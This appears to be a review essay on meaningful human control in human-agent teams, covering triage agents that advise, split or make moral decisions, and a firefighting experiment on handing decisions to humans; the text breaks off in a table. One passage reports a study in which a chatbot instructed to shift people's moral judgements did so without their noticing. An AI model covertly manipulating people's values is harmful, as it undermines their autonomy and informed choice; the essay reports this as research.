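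Wolff found no meaningful difference between human and AI advisers in any of the four studies, which agrees with the results from the bridge experiment and the cadets. If human advice has as much influence as machine advice, "automation bias" may be the wrong name for much of the influence seen in the advice design, and a hospital would not solve the problem by replacing the agent with a colleague. But an agent can advise on every patient and in many hospitals at once, so a single flaw in its data could affect far more decisions than one colleague's bad judgement.

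People may also fail to notice the influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements, and another four with a control agent. The first chatbot moved their judgements in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations. Two weeks later, the shifts had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1. The control agent produced no change. Participants were unaware of the attempt to persuade them and rated both agents equally convincing. A triage agent has no instructions to persuade anyone, so its effect could be much smaller. But if people can't tell when an agent has changed their moral judgement, their report that they felt in control is poor evidence that the agent didn't influence them.

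### Who feels responsible for advised decisions

The professionals reported a strong sense of responsibility, but van der Waa and colleagues give no rating from the solo round to compare it with. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) compares cadets acting as drone operators without an AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's behaviour influenced their decisions in morally difficult situations, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one. An implicit measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens, rose in the morally difficult situations. A person can therefore report feeling less responsible for a decision while other measures indicate a stronger sense of having caused it.

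Health professionals have also questioned whether responsibility stays entirely with the person who decides. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British doctor noted that doctors sign the treatment orders, but asked how much of the blame for wrong advice falls on the developers. An emergency physician interviewed for *Ethical implications of AI-driven clinical decision support systems on healthcare resource allocation* raised the same question and asked whether the hospital might also be responsible. Most participants in the British study thought that clinicians should bear the ultimate responsibility. Under the advice design, doctors would then be answerable for errors that the design makes hard to see.

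### Advice can also correct the doctor

A doctor deciding alone can misread a card, overlook a patient's fitness or act on a prejudice. A recommendation that prompts a second look may bring the decision closer to the doctor's own values. The NATO definition of control also requires an informed choice, and a doctor who refuses all advice may be unable to make one. In the experiment by Van den Bosch and colleagues, participants complied with the guidelines more often and saved more patients with the advice agent than alone, although everyone had done the solo round first.

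Advice from current language models may also be better than advice from an agent trained on ten laypeople's choices. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* concludes that language models can give high-quality ethical advice, then tests whether 658 people would trust it. Good advice makes deference less dangerous, but a person who would have followed bad advice just as readily still lacks control over the decision.

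The argument that doctors will correct the agent's mistakes is strongest where they can check its advice. If the agent keeps overestimating survival on the ward, patients will die there more often than predicted, and doctors can learn to discount its estimates. But when it recommends which of two equally ill patients should get the last bed, no later outcome can prove it right or wrong, so doctors have little opportunity to learn when to distrust it. Their confidence in their own judgement may also matter. In simulated battlefield experiments described in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, AI assistance appeared to make little difference to whether people shot in simple situations where they were confident in what they saw. Doctors deciding who gets a scarce intensive care bed rarely have that kind of confidence.

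Tossell and colleagues recommend that a moral adviser present competing values together instead of arguing for one conclusion. In triage, the agent could keep the survival estimates but replace its recommendation with the strongest reasons for each placement. The doctor would then have no single answer to rely on, but reading the reasons would take time while patients deteriorate. In both triage studies the agent showed the statistics and the recommendation together, so neither study tested whether the estimates alone would have helped doctors as much while influencing their moral choices less.

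## The agent sorts decisions and hands the moral ones to the human

Unlike the advice design, the divided design reduces the number of decisions the doctor makes, because the agent places the patients whose care is straightforward. Whether the doctor stays in control depends on how well the agent can tell these patients from those who need a moral decision, and on whether it can place its own patients without limiting the doctor's options for the rest.

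### From questionnaire to split caseload

After value elicitation, the agent combines the resulting rules with the medical guidelines to infer what care the doctor would want to give each new patient, and checks which beds are free. If it can place the patient without weighing one person's moral claim against another's, it keeps the case; otherwise it passes it to the doctor.

The patient overview on the screen shows which patients are assigned to the doctor and which to the agent. The doctor can ask the agent why it split the cases this way and what it intends to do with its own patients, and can change the split. The doctor and the agent then work through their patients at the same time.

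Van der Waa and colleagues argue that an agent needs a less sophisticated model of moral values to recognise a moral decision than to make one. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) propose a firefighting version of the design, in which a robot could predict moral sensitivity from features such as the number of victims, how long the fire has burned and the risk of collapse. A questionnaire or crowdsourcing could establish which features matter. Most people will agree that sending firefighters into an unstable building to save two victims is a moral decision, even if they disagree about whether to do it. The robot only has to learn the judgement they share, which suggests why a less sophisticated model could be enough. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen,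 van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) call this ability to recognise moral decisions a light form of moral agency and suggest that it can often be useful.

A simpler model is not necessarily safer. If the agent wrongly passes on a routine case, the doctor sees it and loses a little time, but if it wrongly keeps a moral case, nothing alerts the doctor to the mistake. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that if the agent's explanations are inaccurate too, the doctor cannot detect the error, and the agent makes moral decisions it was not designed for. Van den Bosch and colleagues caution that separating easy cases from difficult ones in advance may be harder than it seems.

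### Two patients with equal scores

Suppose a doctor in the interview study gives priority to medical staff and to parents, and answers "no priority" for age and gender. One intensive care bed is free, and two severely ill patients are waiting. One is a paramedic without children, the other a teacher with two children. Severe symptoms count for 3 points, and each value rule adds or subtracts 0.25:

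*paramedic: 3 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 3.0*

*teacher: 3 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 3.0*

Both patients are above the 2.5 points needed for intensive care, so the agent can detect that they are competing for the bed. To choose between them, it would need to know whether the doctor gives more weight to a patient's medical job than to a patient having children, which the questionnaire doesn't cover. The agent therefore passes both patients to the doctor, who can consider the question now that it has come up, along with facts the formula omits, such as fitness.

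Now suppose the doctor also gives priority to women, the paramedic is a man and the teacher is a woman. The paramedic's score falls to 2.75 and the teacher's rises to 3.25. Both still need the only bed, so by the logic of the design the doctor should decide. But the published rule passes patients to the doctor only when their scores are equal, so it misses this moral conflict. The later experiment's wider rule also covers close scores, but it can still miss conflicts between patients whose scores are further apart.

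The agent also used the value rules to place the patients it kept, so it could send someone like the severely ill bus driver described earlier to the ward and treat the case as routine. The study therefore tested an agent that made many moral decisions with a crude model and passed the ties to the human, whereas the design calls for an agent that only recognises such decisions.

### Faster work, but a harder job to follow

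The professionals in the interview study said the split helped them focus on their own patients. The work felt faster than with the advice agent, which they liked, although they found the fast pace unpleasant under the other two designs. Four of the seven were interested in the divided design, especially in a more "mature" version whose agent would also supply the survival statistics they had seen in the advice round.

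Research on other kinds of teamwork gives some support for these benefits. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) reports that Hemmer and colleagues found people performed better and were more satisfied when an agent delegated tasks to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so. But a person who doesn't know that an agent is choosing their tasks has little control over the choice, so these gains do not show that the human is in charge.

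Five professionals agreed or strongly agreed that it was difficult to keep an overview of the patients and the available beds. They felt they had to watch all the patients, including the agent's, and three stressed that doing this alongside their own cases often put them under so much pressure that they could not exercise adequate control. The other two had noticed that the agent followed the values they had stated. They relied on it and felt they had more time for their own patients as a result.

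All the professionals, including the five who kept watching, said they trusted the agent's decisions about the patients it kept. The five said they watched because its placements affected their own options, for instance by filling the intensive care beds. A more accurate agent would not solve this problem, because it would fill beds too. The screen already showed the number of occupied beds, but that was not enough. In the later experiment, participants without medical training said they had a relatively good overview, so the difficulty may not be universal.

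The professionals also felt slightly less responsible for the patients' well-being, with ratings averaging 4.16 out of 5, compared with 4.58 under the advice design. Seven whole-number ratings cannot average 4.16, but six can average 4.17, so the figure probably comes from the six professionals who tried the divided design. The difference then amounts to two or three of them lowering their rating by one point. A change this small in so few people doesn't establish much by itself, but it fits their interviews, from which Van der Waa and colleagues concluded that professionals felt responsible only for their own decisions and not for everything the team decided.

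### What the override is worth

All the professionals valued being able to overrule the agent's allocation and said it contributed to their sense of control. Stating their values beforehand did not have this effect, even when they could see that the agent was following those values.

Van der Waa and colleagues do not report how often anyone used the override, or whether it led to better decisions. Two professionals left patients with the agent without reading its reasons for keeping them, because reading took too long. Another left patients with the agent so that they would receive care sooner. This makes sense when patients deteriorate while they wait, and choosing not to step in is a kind of control. But speed then determined who made the decision, whether or not the case was morally sensitive.

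Verhagen and colleagues suggest a way to measure whether an override works. When the agent keeps a case, there are four possible outcomes:

| | The doctor takes the case back | The doctor leaves it with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The case is morally sensitive | Hit | Miss |
| The case is routine | False alarm | Correct rejection |

They argue that hits and misses matter most for human control and that false alarms are less of a problem. But in triage, false alarms can do harm. Van der Waa and colleagues found that the professionals wanted to make as many decisions as possible even when their workload was high. A doctor who takes back routine cases loses the time the agent was supposed to save, and the patients at the end of the queue get sicker. The researchers concluded that designers may need to protect people from their tendency to take on too much.

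An override is therefore most useful to a doctor who can tell which few cases to take back. To do that, the doctor needs time to check the agent's cases and a way to see that a case is morally sensitive before the agent acts. When beds are scarce, the doctor may be unable to see this in time, even if the agent sorts each patient correctly by its own rules.

### When a routine placement takes the last bed

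In a hypothetical example, a hospital has one intensive care bed and one ward bed left. The doctor has answered "no priority" to every question, so the agent places patients by symptoms alone. Three patients arrive some time apart, and no beds become free in between.

| Patient | Condition | Beds free on arrival | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Average symptoms | 1 intensive care, 1 ward | Keeps the case and uses the ward bed |
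| Ben | Severe symptoms, very fit | 1 intensive care | Keeps the case and uses the intensive care bed |
| Carla | Severe symptoms, less fit | None | Passes the case to the doctor |

Anna and Ben each get the care that matches their symptoms, and nobody else is competing for their beds when they arrive. Only Carla's case looks like a moral decision, so the agent passes it to the doctor, as the design requires. By then, the doctor can only send her home or keep her waiting for a bed.

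If all three had been waiting together, the doctor might have sent Anna home, put Ben on the ward in the hope that he was fit enough to recover there, and given Carla intensive care. The doctor might also have given Ben intensive care instead. Either way, the doctor would have made the choice, whereas in the sequence above the order of arrival determined it. This has the same effect as the autonomous agent's first-come rule for ties, although nobody chose to apply that rule here.

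The agent overlooks this because it assesses each case's moral sensitivity based on who is waiting at that moment. Ben's case becomes sensitive because of Carla, who has not arrived yet. Verhagen and colleagues' classification has the same problem. If the doctor leaves Ben with the agent, the decision counts as a correct rejection when Ben arrives but looks like a miss once Carla is there. The experiment's guideline scores could not reveal the problem either, because the medical expert judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free.

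Van der Waa and colleagues list decisions about who gets the last ward or intensive care bed among the morally sensitive ones in their task. By that description, the agent should have left the decisions about both Anna and Ben to the doctor. Van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision more broadly, as one that affects human values, even if the effect comes only later in a chain of decisions. On their account, meaningful human control rules out "any autonomous machine behavior that influences the decision's outcome". Taken literally, this would forbid the agent to place almost anyone, since every bed it fills is one the doctor cannot use later. A more workable requirement is that the agent should not use up something on its own if a foreseeable moral decision will depend on it.

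A doctor working alone might also have given Ben the last intensive care bed, without knowing about Carla. But a doctor can anticipate a patient like her and keep the bed free. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe that many participants in their experiment did this by sending severely ill but fairly fit patients to the ward, though their data could not confirm that participants used this strategy or that it helped. If participants did use it, they were treating a seemingly routine placement as a moral choice. An agent that applies a fixed threshold to each patient cannot do that, and it may fill the bed that the doctor was trying to save.

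This also explains why keeping an overview was so demanding. To use the override in time, the doctor would have to take Ben back before Carla arrived. Nothing about Ben's case would prompt the doctor to do this, so they would have to keep track of the agent's patients, the remaining beds and the likely arrivals, which is much of the work the agent was meant to take over.

### Keeping the last bed within the doctor's control

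One remedy is for the agent to fill the first two of three intensive care beds and reserve the third for the doctor to assign. This would be control in advance, like the drone operator's planned route around the sacred buildings. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making moral decisions in advance as far as possible, and allowing last-minute changes when more is known. The doctor could set the number of reserved beds before the shift and release one when it seemed right.

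Reserving a bed could mean only that the doctor decides who gets it, so the bed need not stay empty. If the doctor holds it for a future patient, someone like Ben may die for lack of a bed that nobody ends up using. Deciding how many beds to reserve is therefore also a moral decision, and the doctor has to make it without knowing who will arrive.

The rule would also have to cover the ward, or Anna would still take the last bed there. In the example, the doctor would then get all three patients. When a hospital is nearly full, most placements involve a last bed, so the doctor would again decide almost everything, and the divided design would save the least work when the doctor is busiest.

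Another remedy is to warn the doctor earlier. In the experiment, the alert came only when a shortage forced the agent to lower someone's care. Such an alert would come with Carla, after both beds were taken. The agent could instead alert the doctor when two beds are left, or when it is about to fill the last one, and wait for an answer.

The agent has to warn the human early enough for them to make a decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare a late handover to a self-driving car that unexpectedly returns control in difficult motorway traffic, which makes the driver a scapegoat for the system's design. But frequent warnings add to the human's work. When eight soldiers tried a search and rescue mission with robots in virtual reality, several said that human control was important but should not mean approving many robot actions.

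A more complex agent could estimate who is likely to arrive next and pass to the doctor any patient whose placement would probably deprive someone else of care. It would then need a forecast as well as a model of values, and the design would lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive. Van der Waa and colleagues also suggest that agents could monitor the doctor's workload, for example through response times or physiological measurements, and adjust how they collaborate. This might help with overload, but it would not prevent the agent from filling the last bed while the doctor is busy.

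Neither triage study tested reserved beds, earlier warnings, forecasts or workload monitoring. The simulation would suit a first test of reserved beds. Researchers could give participants the same sequence of patients with and without a reserve, and record how many patients died waiting for the doctor to decide and how often the doctor, rather than the order of arrival, determined who got the last bed.

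## How many decisions the agent should keep: the firefighting experiment

In the triage studies, the agent in the divided design had one fixed rule for passing patients to the doctor, so neither study shows what happens when an agent keeps more decisions or fewer. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) tested this by having each of its 72 participants work with two agents in a simulated fire. One agent passed 71% of the decisions to the human, and the other passed 19%. The researchers also gave three groups of participants different explanations of why a decision went to the human or the agent. They publicly registered their hypotheses and methods beforehand, so readers can check which predictions failed.

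### A burning office building

The Rotterdam fire brigade already uses robots to explore burning buildings and extinguish fires. Firefighters mostly steer them by remote control. The researchers modelled their simulation on this work, but their robot acts by itself. It searches 14 offices for victims and fires while the participant watches a floor plan and communicates with it through buttons and messages. The building can burn for 150 game minutes before it collapses. Each game minute lasts six seconds, so a round takes at most 15 minutes.

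Four kinds of decision come up:

- whether to go on searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire
- whether to extinguish the fire or evacuate first, when the robot finds mildly injured people in a burning office
- whether to send in firefighters to locate the source of the fire
- whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim

If the robot extinguishes the fire first, iron may fall from the roof and block the exit, and if it evacuates first, the fire may spread. But participants could not cause a firefighter's death, because firefighters who enter a building that is too dangerous always turn back.

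### Predicting moral sensitivity

Both agents calculated a moral sensitivity score for each decision and passed the decision to the human if the score was above a threshold. To develop the scores, the researchers asked expert firefighters which features of a fire mattered most for each kind of decision. They then described two versions of each decision to 54 people, who rated its moral sensitivity from 0 to 6 and said what would have to change for them to rate it higher or lower. The researchers used the resulting 1,153 data points to fit a linear regression for each of the four kinds of decision. They dropped the length of time the fire had been burning because it did not significantly predict the ratings.

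If 54 people each rated eight situations, they gave at most 432 direct ratings, so most of the 1,153 data points probably come from changes that people imagined rather than situations they were shown. Answers from the same person also tend to resemble each other, which makes the regressions less certain than they would be with 1,153 independent ratings.

This is the formula for the choice between extinguishing and evacuating first:

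*moral sensitivity = 2.20 + (0.31 × number of victims) + smoke + fire source*

Smoke adds nothing if it spreads fast, subtracts 0.41 if it spreads at normal speed and subtracts 2.22 if it spreads slowly. The fire source adds 1.73 if nobody has located it yet, and nothing otherwise.

To set the thresholds, the researchers asked the same 54 people how comfortable they would be with an agent making each decision. On average, comfort turned into discomfort at a moral sensitivity of 4.2. The researchers treated this as the appropriate handover point and set one agent's threshold below it and the other's above it. The less autonomous agent hands over every decision that scores above 3.5, and the more autonomous agent hands over only those above 5.0. Participants could always take a decision back or give one to the agent.

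Suppose the robot finds one mildly injured person in a burning office. Smoke is spreading fast, and nobody knows where the fire started:

*2.20 + 0.31 + 0 + 1.73 = 4.24*

The less autonomous agent asks the participant whether to extinguish or evacuate first. The more autonomous agent decides by itself, following firefighting guidelines as far as possible. The guidelines normally recommend extinguishing first, but evacuation may have to come first when smoke spreads fast from an unknown source. Since 4.24 is just above 4.2, the researchers thought the participant should take this decision back from the more autonomous agent.

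Small changes in the situation can change who decides:

| Victims | Smoke | Fire source | Score | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow | Unknown | 2.02 | Keeps the decision | Keeps the decision |
| 1 | Fast | Known | 2.51 | Keeps the decision | Keeps the decision |
| 1 | Fast | Unknown | 4.24 | Passes it on | Keeps the decision |
| 3 | Fast | Unknown | 4.86 | Passes it on | Keeps the decision |
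| 4 | Fast | Unknown | 5.17 | Passes it on | Passes it on |

Five additional victims would raise the score by less than finding the source of the fire lowers it. Similarly, the score for sending in firefighters to locate the source is highest when the temperature is close to the safety limit, and lower when it is clearly above or below. People seem to have rated a decision as more sensitive when the right answer was unclear. Uncertainty is a sensible reason to involve a human, but it is different from how much is at stake. An agent with these formulas can keep a decision that affects several lives because the answer looks obvious.

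The scores also don't reflect how one decision affects the next, the same problem that arose with the last hospital beds. For example, the more autonomous agent keeps the choice between searching and firefighting when the number of victims and the source of the fire are unknown and 100 minutes remain, because that choice scores 4.70. But the choice influences how many fires the team puts out, which later determines whether firefighters can safely enter to rescue a critically injured victim. By the time the participant receives the rescue decision, the safe option may be gone.

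### People agreed more with the agent that kept less

| Measure | Effect size | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent's competence | 0.11 | 0.34 | No significant difference |
| Moral trust | 0.36 | < 0.005 | Higher for the less autonomous agent |
| Stated agreement with who decides | 0.33 | < 0.01 | Higher for the less autonomous agent |
| Share of the agent's allocations left unchanged | 0.63 | < 0.0001 | Higher for the less autonomous agent |
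| Meaningful human control score | 0.26 | < 0.05 | Higher for the less autonomous agent |

Moral trust is trust in qualities such as sincerity and integrity. Verhagen and colleagues do not say which effect size measure they used, and the values come from tests that rank the results, so they are most useful for comparison with each other. Some of the differences are small in the original units. Moral trust averaged 5.81 out of 7 for the less autonomous agent and 5.44 for the more autonomous one, and the control scores were 50.6 and 46.9 out of 100.

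The researchers varied the order of the agents, the order of the buildings and the agents' names across participants, and none of these made a significant difference. This variation makes the comparison cleaner than the one in the triage experiment, where each design always came with the same patients.

They conclude that people prefer more involvement to greater agent autonomy. The results for trust and agreement support this, but participants' stated preferences are weaker evidence. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference between the agents, even though one handed over nearly four times the share of decisions that the other did. Of these 38, 22 (less than a third of the full sample) preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and 5 had no preference.

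A stronger argument for the lower threshold is that participants made little use of their power to intervene. When the more autonomous agent kept a decision with a score from 4.2 to 5.0, they took it back only 27% of the time on average. By the researchers' own standard, participants missed nearly three quarters of the decisions that a human should have made. Participants varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. In interviews with 22 participants, those who had not intervened mostly said they trusted the agents and found them competent, predictable and ethical.

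An agent with a lower threshold passes these decisions to the human without waiting for an objection. The human then keeps each decision unless they choose to give it to the agent. This matters most for people who trust the agent, because they are the least likely to check which decisions it has kept.

### Explaining the consequences

Both agents described the situation and the options, showed the predicted moral sensitivity and stated who would decide. One group of participants received no further information. The second also saw a chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the predicted sensitivity compared with an average prediction. The third instead saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options, which the researchers had written beforehand.

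Participants who saw the consequences overruled the agents' allocations more often than either of the other groups (p < 0.05 in both comparisons, with an overall effect size of 0.34), mainly by assigning decisions to themselves. For individual decisions, the type of explanation was only weakly associated with what participants did (0.086 on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one).

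That figure implies about 1,900 decisions, or about 26 per participant. The test for that result treats the decisions as independent, so a few people who intervened often could make it look more certain than it is. The comparison of the three groups avoids this problem by using one agreement rate per person for each agent, and it also showed an effect.

According to the paper's abstract, the effect was also greater when moral sensitivity was higher. With the more autonomous agent, participants who saw the consequences took back a growing share of decisions once the score rose above 4.1, while the shares in the other groups stayed fairly flat. But this pattern comes from a chart that divides the decisions into small sets, with an average of 25 decisions per set and 12 in the smallest. Verhagen and colleagues report no statistical test of the pattern, so it is better treated as something to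 test in another experiment.

The researchers interpret the additional interventions as people taking on greater moral responsibility. The interviews partly support this. Human control and responsibility came up as a reason for taking a decision back five times among participants who saw the consequences, four times among those who saw the feature chart, and not at all among those who received no additional information. One participant said that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". However, all three groups could see how sensitive the agent thought a decision was, so participants could give this reason without knowing the consequences.

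Simply listing what might go wrong may also make a decision look more alarming. The researchers chose which consequences to mention and how to word them, and a different list might have led participants to leave more decisions with the agent. In their 2024 paper on the same design, Verhagen and colleagues had required that the robot's explanations not bias the operator. The experiment shows that the explanations changed who decided, but it can't show whether they did this by informing participants or by worrying them.

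### The predictions that failed

Of the eight hypotheses, the results confirmed two and partly confirmed another two. The other four failed:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| People trust the competence of the less autonomous agent more | Not confirmed |
| They trust the competence of the more autonomous agent less when it explains consequences | Not confirmed |
| Moral trust is higher in the less autonomous agent | Confirmed |
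| Moral trust in the more autonomous agent is highest without additional information, lower with the feature chart and lowest with consequences | Not confirmed |
| When both agents explain consequences, people agree less with the more autonomous one | Partly confirmed |
| People agree less with the more autonomous agent when it explains consequences than when it gives either of the other explanations | Partly confirmed |
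| People have more meaningful control over the less autonomous agent | Confirmed |
| People have more meaningful control when the agents explain consequences | Not confirmed |

The first partial confirmation arose because people agreed less with the more autonomous agent, whatever it explained. The second arose because participants who saw the consequences overruled both agents more often but, when asked, did not express significantly less agreement.

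The last failure matters most for design because the paper recommends that agents explain potential consequences. These explanations made people intervene more but did not significantly raise their control scores, possibly because they helped one part of the score and hurt another. In the group that received explanations, how well participants intervened was less often the weakest part of the score than in the other groups, but their experience of control, which includes time pressure and keeping an overview, was more often the weakest.

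### How the researchers scored control

The control score adapts the cascade approach, a method from research on automated driving. Before the experiment, Verhagen and colleagues had discussed with five experts from engineering, law, human factors and computer science how to measure meaningful human control. Most of the experts thought the cascade approach was useful for measuring the tracing condition, which concerns whether some human understands the system and can answer for what it does. But one warned that combining everything into a final number loses information, and the others agreed.

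The version used in the experiment has five components:

- a questionnaire about experienced control, adapted from the triage interviews
- a quiz about the state of the fire and the right response to it
- a quiz about what the agent had done and how it allocated decisions
- a log of whether the participant intervened at the right moments
- ratings of how morally responsible the participant held themselves and the agent

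The researchers converted each of the five components to a scale from 0 to 1 and used the lowest value as the final score, so a participant who did badly on one component got a low score even if they did well on the other four. This fits the idea that control requires all the components, but it makes the final score depend heavily on how well each one is measured.

The quiz about the agent was the lowest-scoring component in 39% of cases, more often than any other. Some of its questions tested important knowledge, such as when the agent would hand over a decision. Others asked which victim the robot had found in a particular office, a detail someone can forget while still understanding how the agent works.

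Participants could score well on the log of interventions more easily with the less autonomous agent. With that agent, they got full marks even if they never intervened, because the researchers considered all its allocations acceptable. With the more autonomous agent, they had to take back every decision that scored from 4.2 to 5.0 to get full marks. The intervention score was the lowest component in 19% of cases with the more autonomous agent and 1% with the less autonomous one. But experienced control was the lowest component twice as often with the less autonomous agent, probably because making more decisions was more demanding for participants.

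Verhagen and colleagues think a value other than 4.2 would hardly have affected their results, since they used it only to score interventions. But the agents' control scores differ by less than four points out of 100, and changing one component could alter a difference that small. The researchers also averaged participants' ratings of their own responsibility and the agent's, and do not mention reversing the second rating. If they did not reverse it, blaming the agent would have raised a participant's control score.

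### Whether people made better decisions

The experiment gives no evidence that decisions improved when participants took them back from the agent. The share of victims rescued did not differ significantly between the agents or between the explanations. Most participants rescued everyone, and even the least successful rescued 82%, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers did not compare the quality of the participants' decisions with that of the agents'.

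The agents also followed firefighting guidelines as far as they could. A participant who took a decision back might choose the same action, or one that the guidelines did not favour. Either choice could still increase what the triage researchers call moral control, if the participant had a moral reason for it. But the experiment did not measure whether decisions matched participants' own values. An expert in the 2024 discussion also pointed out that a human in control can still make a mistake, so more control need not mean better decisions.

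The researchers recruited laypeople, not firefighters, through their university and personal contacts. At least 68 of the 72 participants were under 35, and 67 had a bachelor's degree or higher. Verhagen (2026), whose dissertation *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* includes the experiment, acknowledges that simplified agents, lay participants and sessions of 10 to 15 minutes limit how far such results apply to real teams. Over several weeks, people might learn to supervise an autonomous agent better, or they might grow used to it and check it less.

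Ibanez's (2024) bachelor's thesis, *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time...*, supervised by Tielman and Verhagen, used a similar simulation to test another way of explaining allocations. Forty students worked with an agent that handed them decisions scoring above 4.1. Making the explanations less detailed as the students gained experience made no significant difference to their supervision or trust, compared with keeping the explanations the same. With about 20 people in each group, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

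The main experiment tested only two thresholds, so it cannot identify the best one. Its results suggest that 3.5 is better than 5.0 for trust and agreement, but with somewhat more workload. It had no condition in which the human made every decision or chose who would make each one. Verhagen and colleagues suspect that people would not like an agent that handed them nearly every decision either.

### What firefighters would let an agent decide

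Professional firefighters gave more varied answers in an earlier survey. Beuker, Mioch and Neerincx (2021), in *Team Design Patterns for Participatory Development of First Response Human-Agent Teaming*, asked 19 of them about a system that predicts how a cloud of hazardous gas will spread. All had leading roles at incidents, and they averaged 21 years' experience. The researchers described three team design patterns. The informing agent shows the current and predicted situation, the advising agent also recommends actions, and the deciding agent chooses actions and carries them out.

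The firefighters first worked through two simulated accidents online, one with chlorine and one with sulphur dioxide, using the informing and advising agents. The researchers then showed them how the deciding agent would handle three of the decisions, and asked whether they would allow this or prefer one of the other agents:

| Decision | What the firefighters chose |
|---|---|
| Alerting the public | 74% chose the advising agent |
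| Warning team members in the danger zone | 74% would let the agent decide |
| Moving the teams that measure gas | Most often the advising agent, but no significant difference |

Beuker and colleagues suggest that firefighters gave up control more readily when a decision had less effect on citizens' safety, but warning colleagues in a gas cloud can also save lives. The firefighters may have thought that a needless warning to a colleague does little harm while a late one could be fatal, and that a public alarm is harder to take back. If so, they were willing to let an agent make a high-stakes decision as long as the right answer was clear. This would match the moral sensitivity ratings, which also seem to depend on how clear the right answer is.

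The answers also varied with expertise. Hazmat officers, who specialise in hazardous substances and are usually responsible for placing the measurement teams, tended to give the agent less autonomy over that decision than the commanders and policy makers did. They also followed the advising agent's recommendations less often, 67% of the time compared with 87.5% for the others. About 5 of the 11 hazmat officers rejected its advice to alert the public, as did 1 of the other 8 firefighters. These groups are too small to establish a general difference, but it makes sense for experts to keep the decisions they know best.

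Some firefighters chose the same agent for all three decisions, while others switched between them. Beuker and colleagues therefore recommended an agent that adapts to the person and the decision, within an agreement about what it may and must not do. The experiment's agents had a separate formula for each kind of decision but used the same threshold for every decision and participant. That threshold came from the average comfort of 54 people, so it is a poor guide to which decisions a particular hazmat officer or commander would want to keep.

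The survey also has a weakness: the firefighters judged the deciding agent from pictures of what it would do, without the pressure of a real incident. A later test by Verhagen suggests that such judgements can be misleading. It compared remote control with a robot that suggests where to search next, explains its suggestion and drives there by itself. The four laypeople who used both systems appreciated the more autonomous robot, but 26 others who only watched videos rated it worse than remote control for workload, awareness of the situation and ease of use. Firefighters might likewise change their minds about the deciding agent, in either direction, after working with it.

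## The agent decides alone from values stated in advance

In the autonomous design, the doctor makes no moral decisions during the shift, whereas in the other two designs the doctor still makes them while patients are waiting. Any control the doctor has comes from the values they state beforehand and the corrections they make afterwards.

### One round of the design

Suppose a doctor states before a shift that parents should have priority for scarce beds. The software turns this into a rule, which the agent uses to place patients. During the shift, the doctor sees it give a bed to a father of two adult sons ahead of a woman who looks after her disabled brother. The doctor asks why, and the agent answers that the man has children. The doctor had meant people with dependants, but cannot change the placement and can only have the rule corrected before the next shift.

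Van der Waa and colleagues intended the design to improve through such corrections. By watching the agent and asking for its reasons, doctors learn how it turns their values into decisions, and can then use the next value elicitation to correct specific errors.

The design depends on repeated rounds, but neither triage study included the correction step. Participants answered the value questionnaire once and worked with the autonomous agent for a single round of 16 patients.

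### When people are too slow or out of reach

Van der Waa and colleagues recommend the design for tasks such as missile defence, where people cannot decide fast enough, and underground search and rescue, where contact with the agent is unreliable. Van Diggelen and colleagues add situations where an enemy jams radio signals or where a robot swarm would need too many human operators. An agent that has to wait for an answer in these situations may decide too late.

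*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes a division of labour for robots that avoids some of this problem. Automatic protection handles collisions and loss of balance, because people react too slowly, while people make ethical judgements and high-stakes decisions when they have enough time. This doesn't help with morally sensitive decisions that must be made faster than a person can make them, which are the decisions the autonomous design is meant for.

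Hospital triage is only a weak reason to use this design. Patients deteriorate while they wait, so speed can save lives, but the doctor is present and can communicate with the agent. In the interview study, the agent waited a fixed time before carrying out each decision, and the doctor could have used this pause to object without slowing the agent further. Even if professionals dislike the design in a hospital, rescue workers might accept it for a robot they cannot reach.

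### What the professionals disliked

All seven health care professionals found working with the autonomous agent uncomfortable. Two blamed how fast patients arrived and two blamed being unable to overrule the agent, but when the interviewer asked about control, all seven stressed that they could not overrule it. Six liked this design least. The seventh favoured it, but only if the human could overrule the agent.

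One professional had no sense of working in a team, because the agent left the human nothing to decide. The group felt less responsible for the patients than with either of the other agents. Four professionals also felt little motivation to supervise, which they attributed to stress and the difficulty of keeping an overview at that speed. This undermines the design's method of improvement, since a doctor who stops watching will notice few errors to correct before the next round.

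None of the professionals experienced the questionnaire as control. Two said the agent had complied with the values they had stated, and three said they understood its reasoning, though one of them did not always agree with its decisions. So seeing the agent follow their answers was not enough to make them feel in control.

Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that people feel more in control when they see the effects of their actions quickly. Reassigning a patient has an immediate result, but a questionnaire answer affects placements much later, and the doctor cannot see what a different answer would have changed. The researchers suggest that an agent could simulate its behaviour under the proposed instructions before a person approves them. A doctor who saw the father's case in such a simulation could have corrected the rule before it affected a real patient.

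### Lower moral load, but less liking

In the experiment by Van den Bosch and colleagues, the 21 participants without medical training rated each round for moral load, liking and believability. Moral load is the effort a person puts into considering and applying moral principles. The researchers used Friedman tests, which compare how the same people rank several conditions, and then compared some conditions in pairs.

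| Measure | Overall test | Result for the autonomous design |
|---|---|---|
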